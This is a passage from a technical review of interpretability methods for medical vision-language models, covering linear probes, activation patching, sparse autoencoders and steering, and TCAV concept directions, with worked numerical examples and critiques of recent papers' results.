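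A probe can also succeed by memorising. In a model whose vectors have 2,560 entries, a linear classifier can usually fit 2,000 training films perfectly, even with random labels. A *control task* measures how much memorising raises accuracy on the test films. The researcher assigns each patient a random label, uses it for all of that patient's films, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

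If the probe scores 90% for effusion and 80% for the random labels, its selectivity is only 10 points, and it may mostly be recognising patients. This can happen only if films from the same patient appear in both the training and the test data. Assigning all of a patient's films to one set or the other, as Kale and Bajwa did, should lower its score on the random labels to about 50%.

Random-label controls don't detect confounders such as chest drains, which predict real collapsed lungs but not random labels, so other controls are needed. When *MedProb* retrained its probes with blank images, they still answered 67–68% of questions correctly, compared with 75–84% with the real images, so much of what they learned came from the questions. This also weakens the paper's main comparison, in which a probe on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma averaged 79.5% and the model's written answers averaged 57.1%,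 because the probe had trained on up to 1,000 answers from each benchmark and the model had not. After the model was fine-tuned on the same benchmarks, its written answers matched the probes' accuracy on one of the three.

A probe for cardiomegaly at the last position before the answer may only detect that the model is about to write "Yes". *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) describes a way to check this by training the probe with one question and testing it with others, including negated ones. If the question changes from "Is the heart enlarged?" to "Is the heart normal in size?", a probe that detects heart size should give the same result, while one that detects "Yes" should give the opposite result.

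### Age, sex and ethnicity

Probes can also recover facts about patients that nobody asked the model for. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), the embeddings of a chest X-ray model predicted sex (AUC 0.93), age (0.82) and race (0.77).

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether such information matters. The researchers removed the parts of image embeddings that a linear classifier could use to recover sex, race and age, then trained new diagnostic classifiers on the rest. This reduced the differences between age groups in how often a classifier called sick patients healthy (underdiagnosis), so the removed information had contributed to those differences. That information may have included more than age itself, such as signs of diseases that are more common in old people. Neither study examined a model that writes text.

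### From encoded to used

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, because the probe is a separate classifier with its own weights, and the pattern it finds may have no effect on the model's later layers.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose models on images altered so that the correct count of something differed from the familiar one. In 62.5% of the cases where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the familiar number, a probe on at least one middle layer assigned the correct number a probability above 50%. The correct count was present in those layers, but the model did not use it in its answer.

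Activation patching tests use by changing the activations. For the running case, it takes three runs with the same note and question.

1. In the clean run, the model receives the film with the enlarged heart, and the program saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives a film with a normal-sized heart.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the normal-sized heart again, but the program replaces one activation with its saved counterpart from the clean run.

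Let *m* be the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No". The effect of the patch is

recovery = (*m*_patched − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_clean − *m*_corrupted).

Suppose *m* is 1.4 for the enlarged heart (a probability of 0.80) and −0.6 for the normal one (0.35). Copying the image tokens over the heart at layer 8 raises *m* from −0.6 to 0.9, which recovers 1.5/2.0 = 75% of the difference. Copying the same number of tokens from the lower lungs raises it only to −0.5, which recovers 5%. At this layer, the tokens over the heart carry most of the information that separates the two answers.

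Some patches succeed trivially. If the two runs differ only in the image, copying all the image tokens before the first layer or the last position after the final layer reproduces the clean run's output exactly. A patch is informative when it is small, such as one region or one attention head.

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the model needs it. The second test often shows little effect when several attention heads carry the same information.

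### CRAFT, tracing failures to attention heads

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used patching to trace two failures of medical models. In one, a false sentence in the prompt overrides a correct reading of the image. In the other, the model gives a definite answer even though a black mask hides the relevant region. They tested three sizes of Hulu-Med, a medical model, and two general-purpose models, InternVL3.5 4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and HealMed-VQA.

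For false sentences, the clean and corrupted runs use the same image and question but different added text. The search has three steps.

1. Patch one layer at a time near the answer position and measure how far the model's preference for the wrong answer returns to its clean level. In Hulu-Med 4B, layers 12 to 17 had the largest effect.
2. Within the important layers, switch off one attention head at a time. Keep the heads whose removal weakens the false sentence's influence but costs little accuracy on ordinary questions.
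3. Switch off all the selected heads together and test the model on the 30% of cases held back from the search.

For masked images, the program weakens whole layers instead of patching them and checks whether the probability of "unknown" rises. The table shows the results for Hulu-Med 4B.

| Test | Measure | All heads on (%) | Random heads off (%) | Selected heads off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence before the question, VQA-RAD | Follows the sentence | 44.6 | 40.8 | 14.4 |
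| False sentence before the answer, VQA-RAD | Follows the sentence | 98.2 | 98.7 | 70.3 |
| Masked region, SLAKE | Answers "unknown" | 37.9 | 45.5 | 65.2 |
| Masked region, HealMed-VQA | Answers "unknown" | 78.4 | 86.8 | 98.2 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, but removing them has larger side effects than the paper's summary suggests. Removing the false-sentence heads lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on questions that Hulu-Med 4B had answered correctly, though the paper calls the damage to ordinary answers negligible. Removing the heads for masked images lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, to 90.7%. For random removal in that test, the paper reports 88.4% in one table and 96.9% in another, so it is unclear whether removing the selected heads or random ones did more damage.

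Some of the extra "unknown" answers may also reflect a general tendency to avoid giving a definite answer. When Zhu, Zeng and colleagues added only mild noise to the relevant region, removing the heads raised the rate of "unknown" from 1.8% to 35.5%. They don't report whether doctors could still read those images.

They also argue that the two failures have separate mechanisms, partly because the two sets of heads don't overlap. This is weak evidence, since random sets of 6 and 10 from Hulu-Med 4B's 1,152 heads would have none in common about 95% of the time. The difference in depth is better evidence, because the heads for false sentences lie mainly in layers 12 to 22 and those for masked images in layers 31 to 35.

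CRAFT also combines patching with probes. One probe detected whether the prompt contained a false sentence, with an AUROC above 0.97 at around layers 17 to 21. A second probe, for whether the model would follow the sentence, performed best three to five layers later. After the researchers removed the selected heads, the false sentence affected the model's answers less, and the second probe performed much worse. The first probe detected the sentence as well as before, so the model still encoded the conflict.

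### Causal tracing in the vision encoder

Patching can also start earlier, inside the vision encoder. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted everyday photographs, restored one encoder token at a time, and measured how much of the lost match between image and text each token recovered. They compared this recovery with the overlap (IoU) between the token's patch and the box around the object named in the text. The correlation was 0.062 in CLIP, over 100 samples, and ranged from −0.02 to 0.09 in six larger models. They conclude that influential tokens often lie outside the object.

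IoU is a poor measure for this comparison. A patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size has an IoU of only 0.05. One of the paper's examples of a mismatch, a token with a recovery of 0.72 and an IoU of 0.049, could therefore be a patch in the middle of the object. The share of the patch that falls inside the box would be more informative. Several other influential tokens didn't touch the box at all, which supports the conclusion and would also fit with the way encoders mix information between patches. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on medical images.

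### Choosing the corrupted input and the metric

The result of a patch depends on what differs between the clean and corrupted inputs.

| Corrupted input | What changes besides the heart's size |
|---|---|
| The same film under heavy noise | Everything visible, and the input no longer looks like an X-ray |
| Another patient's film with a normal-sized heart | Build, lungs, implants and perhaps the view |
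| The same film with the heart made smaller | Possible traces of editing |

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, argue for editing only what the question asks about instead of adding strong noise. They inspected their edited photographs, discarded about 10%, and kept only cases where the edit changed the model's answer from right to wrong. Keeping only those cases makes recovery easier to measure, but on medical data it would exclude patients for whom the note determined the model's answer.

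The kind of corruption can change the measured recovery considerably. In Qwen-2.5, one of the models Kumar S and colleagues tested, the highest recovery for a single token averaged 0.54 with diffusion noise and 0.80 with blur.

A researcher would trace the note's influence by keeping the film the same and changing the text. Deleting "heart failure" shifts all later words, so positions in the two runs no longer match. *CRAFT* handles this by counting back from the answer and patching only eight tokens around it. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues chose eight because the resulting layer profile agreed best with the median over several window sizes. But a middle-sized window is likely to be close to the median, so this agreement doesn't show that an eight-token window finds the right layers.

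Wang and colleagues' metric can also mislead because it measures only the rise in the correct answer's score. If a patch raises the scores for both "Yes" and "No" by 2, the metric shows a gain of 2 although the answer is no closer to changing. The gap *m* avoids this problem because it stays the same when both scores rise equally.

In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) counted changed answers instead. In about 23% of 420 patches, mostly on LLaVA, the model went from accepting a false statement about a photograph to rejecting it. This count includes a patch that moves *m* from −0.1 to 0.1 but not one that moves it from −3 to −0.1. Thube also copied in activations from unrelated cases to check that the effect didn't come simply from disturbing the model.

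The recovery formula becomes unstable when the two runs barely differ. If the normal-sized heart lowers *m* only from 1.4 to 1.3, a fluctuation of 0.05 looks like a recovery of 50%. Such a small difference is likely whenever the note dominates the model's answer, so reports should give the three values of *m* as well as the percentage.

### Checking a probe on one patient

A probe summarises many films, which makes it a global method. Patching can test whether the information it found affected one patient's answer. After training a probe for heart size at some layer, the researcher copies only the part of the clean activation that lies along the probe's weights:

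*h*_new = *h*_corrupted + [(*h*_clean − *h*_corrupted)·*u*] *u*, with *u* = *w*/‖*w*‖.

If copying the whole vector raises *m* from −0.6 to 0.9, and copying only the part that the probe uses raises it to 0.8, that part accounts for most of the effect. If copying that part raises *m* only to −0.5, the layer encoded heart size, but this answer depended on something else in the vector. Copying changes of the same length along random directions provides a baseline. A negative result applies only to that layer and position, since the model may use a copy of the information elsewhere.

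A positive result can reflect a confounder in the probe's training data. If many of the enlarged hearts in the training films had surgical wires in front of them, *w* may partly represent wires. The best pair of films for the test is therefore the patient's own film and a copy in which only the heart is smaller. The wires are the same in both, so the difference between the activations should contain little information about them.

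Repeating the test on many patients would show how often the model uses what the probe found. Neither *MedProb* nor Kale and Bajwa ran such a test, and both caution that their probes don't show what the model uses. A probe's weights can also mix several concepts, which is one reason to patch concept directions or sparse features instead.

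## Neurons and sparse features

A probe can only find concepts that a researcher has chosen and labelled. A probe trained to detect heart size, for example, doesn't show whether the model also represents surgical wires or the wording of the question. If each unit in the model stood for one recognisable concept, researchers could list what the model represents without choosing the concepts in advance.

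### Why one neuron responds to several things

A neuron is one entry of an activation vector. To explain it, researchers run the model over a dataset, collect the inputs on which the neuron's value is highest, and look for what they have in common. Often these inputs have nothing in common. For example, the top inputs for one neuron might be X-rays with pacemakers, X-rays of rotated patients, and questions containing the word "mild".

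*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the usual hypothesis for this, *superposition*. A layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so it gives each one a direction in activation space and lets the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and represents three findings:

- an enlarged heart as (1, 0);
- edema as (−0.5, 0.87);
- a collapsed lung as (−0.5, −0.87).

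All three findings change the first neuron's value, so that neuron has no single meaning. The scheme still works if the findings rarely occur together, because they interfere only when they do. For example, edema and a collapsed lung of equal strength add up to (−1, 0), the opposite of the vector for an enlarged heart.

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) checked whether features add up this way in MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays to reports. They placed two X-rays in opposite corners of a blank canvas and tried to rebuild the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two separate vectors. The rebuilt and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. As with nearest neighbours, this figure is hard to judge without the average similarity between unrelated X-rays. The weights also varied widely (0.49 ± 0.32).

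### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the overlapping directions. For an activation vector *x*, it calculates

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc) and then *x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec.

The encoder produces *f*, which has many more entries than *x*, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each entry is a *sparse feature*. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction *dᵢ*, a column of *W*_dec, and adds the results to rebuild *x*. In the simplest version, training minimises

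‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*,

where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes most features to zero. The model under study doesn't change.

In the two-neuron example, let the encoder and decoder both use the three directions above, with no biases and λ = 0.1. A film with edema of strength 2 has *x* = (−1, 1.73). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, so *f* = (0, 2, 0). The reconstruction is exact and the loss is 0.2.

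A film with an enlarged heart of strength 2 and edema of strength 1 has *x* = (1.5, 0.87). The products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the edema is missing from *f*, and the loss is 0.90. A better encoder could separate the two findings, with values of 2 and 1, giving a loss of 0.30. But a fourth feature in the direction (0.87, 0.5) would represent the pair with a single value of 1.73 and a loss of 0.17. Training therefore favours one feature for "enlarged heart with edema" over two separate ones. The two findings often occur together in heart failure, so medical dictionaries probably contain many combined features like this one.

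Newer autoencoders control sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the *K* largest features. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and its training penalises the number of active features instead of their size. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several nested dictionaries at once, so its first few hundred features must roughly reconstruct the input on their own.

### Naming features and scoring the names

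Training produces thousands of numbered features without names. Researchers usually have a second model name them:

1. Collect inputs that activate the feature strongly and inputs that don't activate it.
2. Give both groups to the second model and ask for a short description.
3. Test the description on new inputs. A model reads it and predicts which of them activate the feature.

The usual score is F₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the fraction of predicted activations that are real and recall *R* is the fraction of real activations that the model predicted. On a balanced test, random guessing gives an F₁ of 0.5, but a name so vague that it fits every input gives 0.67.

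A feature name's score also depends on the choice of test inputs. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, took naming examples from the top tenth of a feature's activations and test examples from the top fifth. A good score is therefore little evidence that the name fits inputs that activate the feature weakly. Randomly chosen negatives are another weakness because they may not reveal that a name is too broad. If a feature responds only to fluid around the left lung, the name "pleural effusion" will still score well unless the test includes effusions on the right.

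Doctors seldom check the names given to neurons and sparse features. One exception is *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text search in which five clinicians reviewed the interpretations.

### A dictionary for a model that writes reports

Bouzid and colleagues studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model with 7 billion parameters that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 16,384 features on the output of layer 15, about halfway through the language model, using 158,555 studies. GPT-4o named and scored 99.5% of the features. Only 288 (1.8%) had an F₁ above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) had an F₁ below 0.5.

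The best features included one for the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96) and one for a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89). A feature for the word "however" scored 0.93, while one labeled as enlargement of the heart's outline scored only 0.43. Recall was consistently higher than precision, which means the names tended to be too broad.

These features may reflect the text of reports more than the images. MAIRA-2 turns each film into 1,369 image tokens, but Bouzid and colleagues kept only the last one to avoid interpreting part of an image. Each study had up to three films and about 219 retained tokens on average, so image tokens made up less than 2% of the training data. Much of the rest came from the radiologists' written findings. The researchers also gave GPT-4o only text when they used it to name the features, because they doubted its ability to read X-rays. A feature named "pleural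 effusions" could therefore respond to the fluid, to the word "effusion", or to both.

The researchers then tested what the features do by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction, here 10*dᵢ*, to the model's activations at every token as it writes. A language model compared each new report with the original. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way with no other significant change. About 35% of reports didn't change at all, and for some features more than half changed only in unintended ways. When the researchers strengthened a feature named for immediate notification by telephone (F₁ 0.86), the model added a collapsed lung and a left pleural effusion to one report but didn't mention a phone call. The detection score measures whether a name predicts when a feature is active, which can differ from how the feature affects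 the output.

### Dictionaries for image encoders

Autoencoders trained on an image encoder avoid the problem of report wording, since the encoder receives only pixels, but they don't show how a language model later uses the information.

Renzulli and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of MedCLIP's image encoder. It expanded 512 neurons to 8,192 features, of which 30% were never active. To measure how specific a neuron or feature was, they calculated its correlation with each diagnostic label and then the entropy of those correlations, which is low if one label dominates. The average entropy was 2.25 bits for the features and 2.38 for the original neurons. This is a very small improvement, equivalent to spreading the correlation evenly over 4.8 labels instead of 5.2.

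MedGemma then used films to name the features and tried to detect which other films activated them. Its accuracy was above 70% for 21 distinct names from the autoencoder and two from the original neurons. But the autoencoder had 16 times as many candidates, so if MedGemma tested all of them, the success rate was 0.26% for the features and 0.39% for the neurons. The paper's density curves, which account for the different numbers of candidates, show a higher proportion of accurate names for the autoencoder. Many of the 21 names combine findings, as expected from the two-neuron example. The list counts "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema" as different concepts.

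In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from two encoders, BiomedParse (medical) and DINOv3 (general-purpose), using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. The best reconstruction explained 94.1% of the variance in the embeddings (*R*² = 0.941). As a control, they trained autoencoders on a BiomedParse encoder with random weights, which reached an *R*² of up to 0.915. Classifiers using the control's features had an AUC of at most 0.651, compared with 0.907 for the original BiomedParse embeddings. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features are meaningful.

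With only ten features, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its AUC on anatomical classification. Random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would keep 55%. The ten features kept about 73% of the AUC above chance, which is still a lot for a vector that originally had 1,536 entries.

The researchers also searched for similar images using a "fingerprint" of each image's five most active features. For BiomedParse, the retrieved images had an average similarity to the query of 0.954 in the original embedding space, compared with 0.976 for a search with the full embedding. Even one feature gave 0.93, so most BiomedParse images may be similar to begin with. For DINOv3, the figures were 0.75 with one feature, 0.83 with five and 0.89 with the full embedding, which shows more clearly how much the extra features add.

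MedGemma 27B described the 100 most specific features in each encoder. A separate run of the same model then picked the right description from five candidates for 70 of the BiomedParse features and 83 of the DINOv3 features, compared with 20 expected by chance. The test was fairly easy because the second run saw the same images used to write the description, and the wrong options came from unrelated features. The dataset also contains only normal anatomy, so the results show that the encoders have features for body parts and scan types, but not whether they have equally clear features for disease.

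### Choosing features by what they do

The steering results for MAIRA-2 suggest choosing features by their effects instead of their names. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) did this for RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, three models that write chest X-ray reports. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on several layers of each model and shortlisted about 500 features per layer whose activity differed most between good and bad reports. They then switched off one feature at a time while the model wrote 100 validation reports, and marked the feature for suppression if errors fell or for boosting if errors rose.

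When a model writes a new report, the program sets the suppressed features to zero and doubles the boosted ones, which turns *f* into *f*′. It then changes the activation *h* to

*h* + α[decode(*f*′) − decode(*f*)].

The subtraction cancels the reconstruction error. An earlier version blended the reconstruction itself into the activation, and quality fell sharply once the reconstruction made up a quarter or more of the mix.

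Steering raised the reports' average scores on GREEN, an automatic measure, from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne. GREEN divides the number of correctly reported findings by the sum of correctly reported findings and significant errors.

However, RadVLM's total number of significant errors on 3,314 test reports rose from 15,379 to 16,014. It missed 654 fewer findings but invented 1,112 more. The formula allows the score to improve even when total errors rise. Suppose a report has three correct findings, three missing ones and two false ones, for a score of 3/8 = 0.375. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the score rises to 4/10 = 0.40, although there are now six errors instead of five. Whether one extra false finding in every three reports is acceptable depends on how the hospital uses the reports.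 On a second dataset, IU-Xray, total errors fell by 713.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also conclude that features worth boosting have similar effects in all three models, while harmful features differ between models. But in the screening of RadVLM, 494 of the 500 shortlisted features at layer 24 increased false findings when switched off, and 450 of 500 at layer 16 reduced errors of severity. When nearly every feature has the same effect, the cause is probably disturbing the layer at all, which may partly explain the similarity between models.

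### PSF-Med and the effect of rewording a question

Doctors may phrase the same question in different ways, such as "Is there cardiomegaly?" or "Does this show an enlarged heart?" *PSF-Med* measures how often rewording a question changes a model's answer. Its current version contains 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 rewordings by GPT-4. GPT-5-mini kept a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. A second model agreed with 91.6% of a sample of these decisions.

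Across nine models, including two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma, between 3% and 37% of rewordings changed the answer. For MedGemma 1.5, the rate was about 12% on all three datasets. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6–8% of answers, while changing the framing, such as from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", changed 25–35%.

A low rate of changed answers isn't necessarily good, because a model can be very consistent without using the film. On questions about whether a finding is present, MedGemma-27B changed its answer less often than MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%), but it also gave the same answer without the image more often (85.0% against 66.4%). The evidence for this trade-off is mixed, though, because the larger model changed its answer more often (10.6% against 6.7%) in the paper's main results for the same hospital's films.

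To look for a cause inside MedGemma-4B, the researchers collected FlipBank, a set of 158 cases in which rewording the question clearly reversed the answer for the same film. They applied a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to the output of layer 17 at the last token before the answer. Feature 3818 consistently showed one of the largest differences between the two wordings.

They then ran the reworded question again and removed the change in this one feature:

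*x*_patched = *x*_reworded − (*f*_reworded − *f*_original) *d*₃₈₁₈.

On average, this restored 44.8% of the lost difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores. The original answer returned in 23 of the 158 cases (15%). For the 38 questions about cardiomegaly, the average was 48.2%, and the original answer returned in seven. Across all 158 cases, 43 recovered less than a quarter of the difference.

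Patching requires both wordings, which a doctor wouldn't normally supply. The researchers therefore also tried setting the feature to zero for every question. They compared this with zeroing another feature of similar average strength and with rewriting each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?"

| Change to MedGemma-4B | Questions with a changed answer (%) | Accuracy (%) |
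|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 78.2 |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8 | 76.9 |
| Another feature set to zero | 15.4 | 78.1 |
| Question rewritten to a fixed template | 12.4 | 77.6 |
| Feature 3818 set to zero and template | 9.2 | 76.1 |

The control makes it likely that feature 3818 affects the answers. The template result is odd, because two questions rewritten in the same way are the same prompt and should get the same answer. The program failed to recognise the finding in 12% of questions, but it would be surprising if these accounted for nearly all the remaining changes. The table covers more MIMIC-CXR questions than the current benchmark contains (4,407 against 3,266), so it seems to come from an earlier version, in which some rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question.

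### What feature 3818 stands for

*PSF-Med* interprets feature 3818 as responding to formal clinical language and making the model more cautious. "Is cardiomegaly present?" gave an activation of 312, while "Big heart?" gave only 23. But in two of the paper's five sample cases, the model was less cautious when the wording was more formal. For example, it answered "No" to the casual "Does this show atelectasis?" and "Yes" to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

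*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, gives a different interpretation, in which the feature distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. The measurements also conflict. The companion paper reports an activation of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?", while *PSF-Med* lists 0–50 for questions of the form "Does this show X?"

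Neither name fits the example that both papers use. The feature activated at 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?", although both questions are fairly formal and ask about presence. The intervention shows that the feature affects some answers, but it is still unclear what the feature represents.

Finding the feature also didn't identify the best place to fix the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned layers 15 to 19, around the feature, and reduced the rate of changed answers from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 questions. Fine-tuning the first 11 layers instead made the "Yes" and "No" scores more stable across wordings.

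### Does the autoencoder fit MedGemma?

MedGemma-4B and the autoencoder are both based on Gemma 3, although the main text of *PSF-Med* says Gemma 2. The names are easy to confuse because Gemma Scope 2, the second release of Google's autoencoders, is for Gemma 3. The appendix gives the exact autoencoder file, which Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists as trained on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, MedGemma 1 and 1.5 also build on Gemma 3. A mismatch between the model and the autoencoder would be a serious problem, because features from one model generation don't carry over to another.

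MedGemma has had extra medical training, however, which may have changed its activations. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this on 100 medical and 100 general text prompts, and the autoencoder reconstructed MedGemma's activations with an *R*² of 0.997 on both. This is good evidence that the directions still cover most of the variance, but the test didn't include X-rays. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the *Gemma Scope 2* autoencoders on text and chat data, so a pattern that appears only when MedGemma processes an X-ray may have no corresponding feature.

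A high *R*² can also hide an error that matters. In *PSF-Med*, the autoencoder left 0.54% of the variance unexplained. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical error is √0.0054, or about 7%, of the activation's usual variation. A slightly enlarged heart could change the activation by less than that. A stricter test would be to replace MedGemma's activations with their reconstructions while it processes films and count how many answers change.

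Another autoencoder might also divide the same activations differently. Google generally recommends dictionaries of about 64,000 or 256,000 features, four to 16 times as many as in *PSF-Med*. In a larger dictionary, feature 3818 might split into several narrower ones. Even an autoencoder of the same size can learn different features if it is trained from a different random starting point. Google has released some autoencoders trained from several starting points, so researchers could check which features reappear, but neither paper on MedGemma reports doing so.

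Each layer also has its own dictionary, so feature 3818 at layer 10 is normally unrelated to feature 3818 at layer 17. *PSF-Med* nevertheless compares "Feature 3818" across seven layers and finds that it peaks at layer 17. This comparison has no clear meaning unless the researchers used the layer-17 autoencoder for all seven layers, in which case a peak at layer 17 would be expected.

In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still released a new set of them for others to use.

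### Using one feature for a global and a local explanation

Despite these problems, a sparse feature has an advantage over a heatmap or a probe's accuracy. The same numbered direction, such as feature 3818, can appear in both a description of the model and an explanation of one answer.

| | Across many inputs (global) | For one question about an effusion (local) |
|---|---|---|
| When it is active | Average of 344.5 for four questions about presence, and 0 for four about exclusion | 0 for the original question, 268 for the reworded one |
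| What it does | Undoing its change restored 44.8% of the score difference on average | Undoing its change moved "Yes" minus "No" from −0.625 to 2.0, restoring 28% of the difference and the answer "Yes" |

The local values can't be inferred from the global ones. If feature 3818 is inactive for both wordings, it can't explain why the answer changed, whatever its average effect.

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that the naming model labels "enlarged heart". The global reading consists of the films and texts across a dataset that activate the feature, even weakly, and the feature's average effect on answers. For the local reading, she runs the model on the film of the patient with the heart failure note and on a copy in which only the heart is smaller, with the same note and question. The feature's activation falls from 12 to 3, and the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" falls from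 1.4 to −0.6. She then lowers only this feature to 3 on the original film. If the score difference falls from 1.4 to 0.5, the feature accounts for 0.9/2.0 = 45% of the effect of the heart's size.

The same comparison can show whether the feature responds to the image or to the note. If its activation stays at 12 when the heart in the image shrinks but falls to 3 when she deletes "heart failure" from the note, the feature responds to the note. The name "enlarged heart" would then be misleading for this patient, even if it fits most of the feature's top examples.

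## Concept methods that give both local and global explanations

Concept methods start with a named concept, whereas sparse features start out as numbers that someone has to name afterwards. A researcher picks a concept that a doctor would recognise, such as an enlarged heart, and measures how much the model's answers depend on it. The same concept can then appear in an explanation of the model's answer for one patient and in a summary of its answers for thousands.

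### Concept directions and TCAV

A *concept direction* is a direction in activation space that separates examples with a named concept from examples without it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known way to use one, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). For the enlarged heart, it works as follows:

1. Collect films that show enlarged hearts and a random set of other films. In some of their experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine.
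2. Train a linear probe on one layer's activations to separate the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept direction *v*.

TCAV then tests whether the direction affects the output. Let *a* be the layer's activation for input *x*, and let *h* be the rest of the model, from that layer to the score to be explained. The local score is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*,

the rate at which the output rises as the activation moves along *v*. For a yes-or-no question, *h* can be the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No". The global score is the share of cases in a class for which *S* is positive.

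Suppose four patients have cardiomegaly, the layer has only two entries, and *v* = (0.8, 0.6).

| Patient | Gradient ∇*h*(*a*) | Local score *S* |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.8 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 |
| C | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| D | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 |

Three of the four scores are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A doctor who saw only this global score would not know that Patient C is an exception.

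The global score also doesn't reflect the size of the local scores. If the local scores for surgical wires were 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and −3.0, the TCAV score for wires would also be 0.75. Both kinds of score also depend on the choice of layer. Near the end of the model, *h* is almost linear in the activation, so its gradient is almost the same for every patient. All patients then get nearly the same local score, and the global score is close to 0 or 1 even if the concept has little effect.

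Any set of images, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images in the comparison set, and test whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. Like the random-label controls for probes, this test doesn't detect confounders such as surgical wires.

One partial remedy is to sort new films by their similarity to *v* and look at the top of the list. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. If the top films for "enlarged heart" all contain wires, the direction needs better examples. Another partial remedy is to use a relative concept, which replaces the random images with examples of a competing concept. Here, the researcher would compare enlarged hearts with normal-sized hearts, both behind wires.

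Kim and colleagues tested TCAV mainly on photographs, but also on a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They report that it gave useful insights when the classifier disagreed with an expert. Slides from iMIMIC, a workshop on interpretability in medical imaging, show TCAV applied to grading the same disease. The six concepts are findings that eye doctors already use, including tiny bulges in blood vessels (microaneurysms), bleeding and newly grown vessels.

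### Combining TCAV with integrated gradients

A local score can be positive even when the concept didn't contribute to the answer. For example, a film with a normal-sized heart can have a positive *S* because making the heart look larger would raise the score for "Yes". Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) add in *Best of both worlds* that the derivative doesn't show how much the probability would change. Moving along the direction could raise it from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

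They demonstrated the problem with images of red or green bars that were either horizontal or vertical. A small network learned to recognise orientation perfectly. Colour was unrelated to orientation in the data, but TCAV still rated it as significant in two of the network's three layers. The network had encoded colour, and its output happened to have a small slope in the colour direction.

Schrouff and colleagues therefore combined TCAV with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline. For a baseline activation *a*′, their *integrated conceptual sensitivity* is

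ICS = [(*a* − *a*′) · *v*] ∫₀¹ ∇*h*(*a*′ + α(*a* − *a*′)) · *v* dα.

The first factor is how far the film's activation lies from the baseline along the concept direction. The integral is the average slope in that direction between the baseline and the activation. If the film lies 2 units along the "enlarged heart" direction and the average slope is 0.15, the concept scores 0.30. If the film's activation is level with the baseline along that direction, the concept scores zero, however steep the slope. The global score is the average over patients, so it keeps the sizes that TCAV discards.

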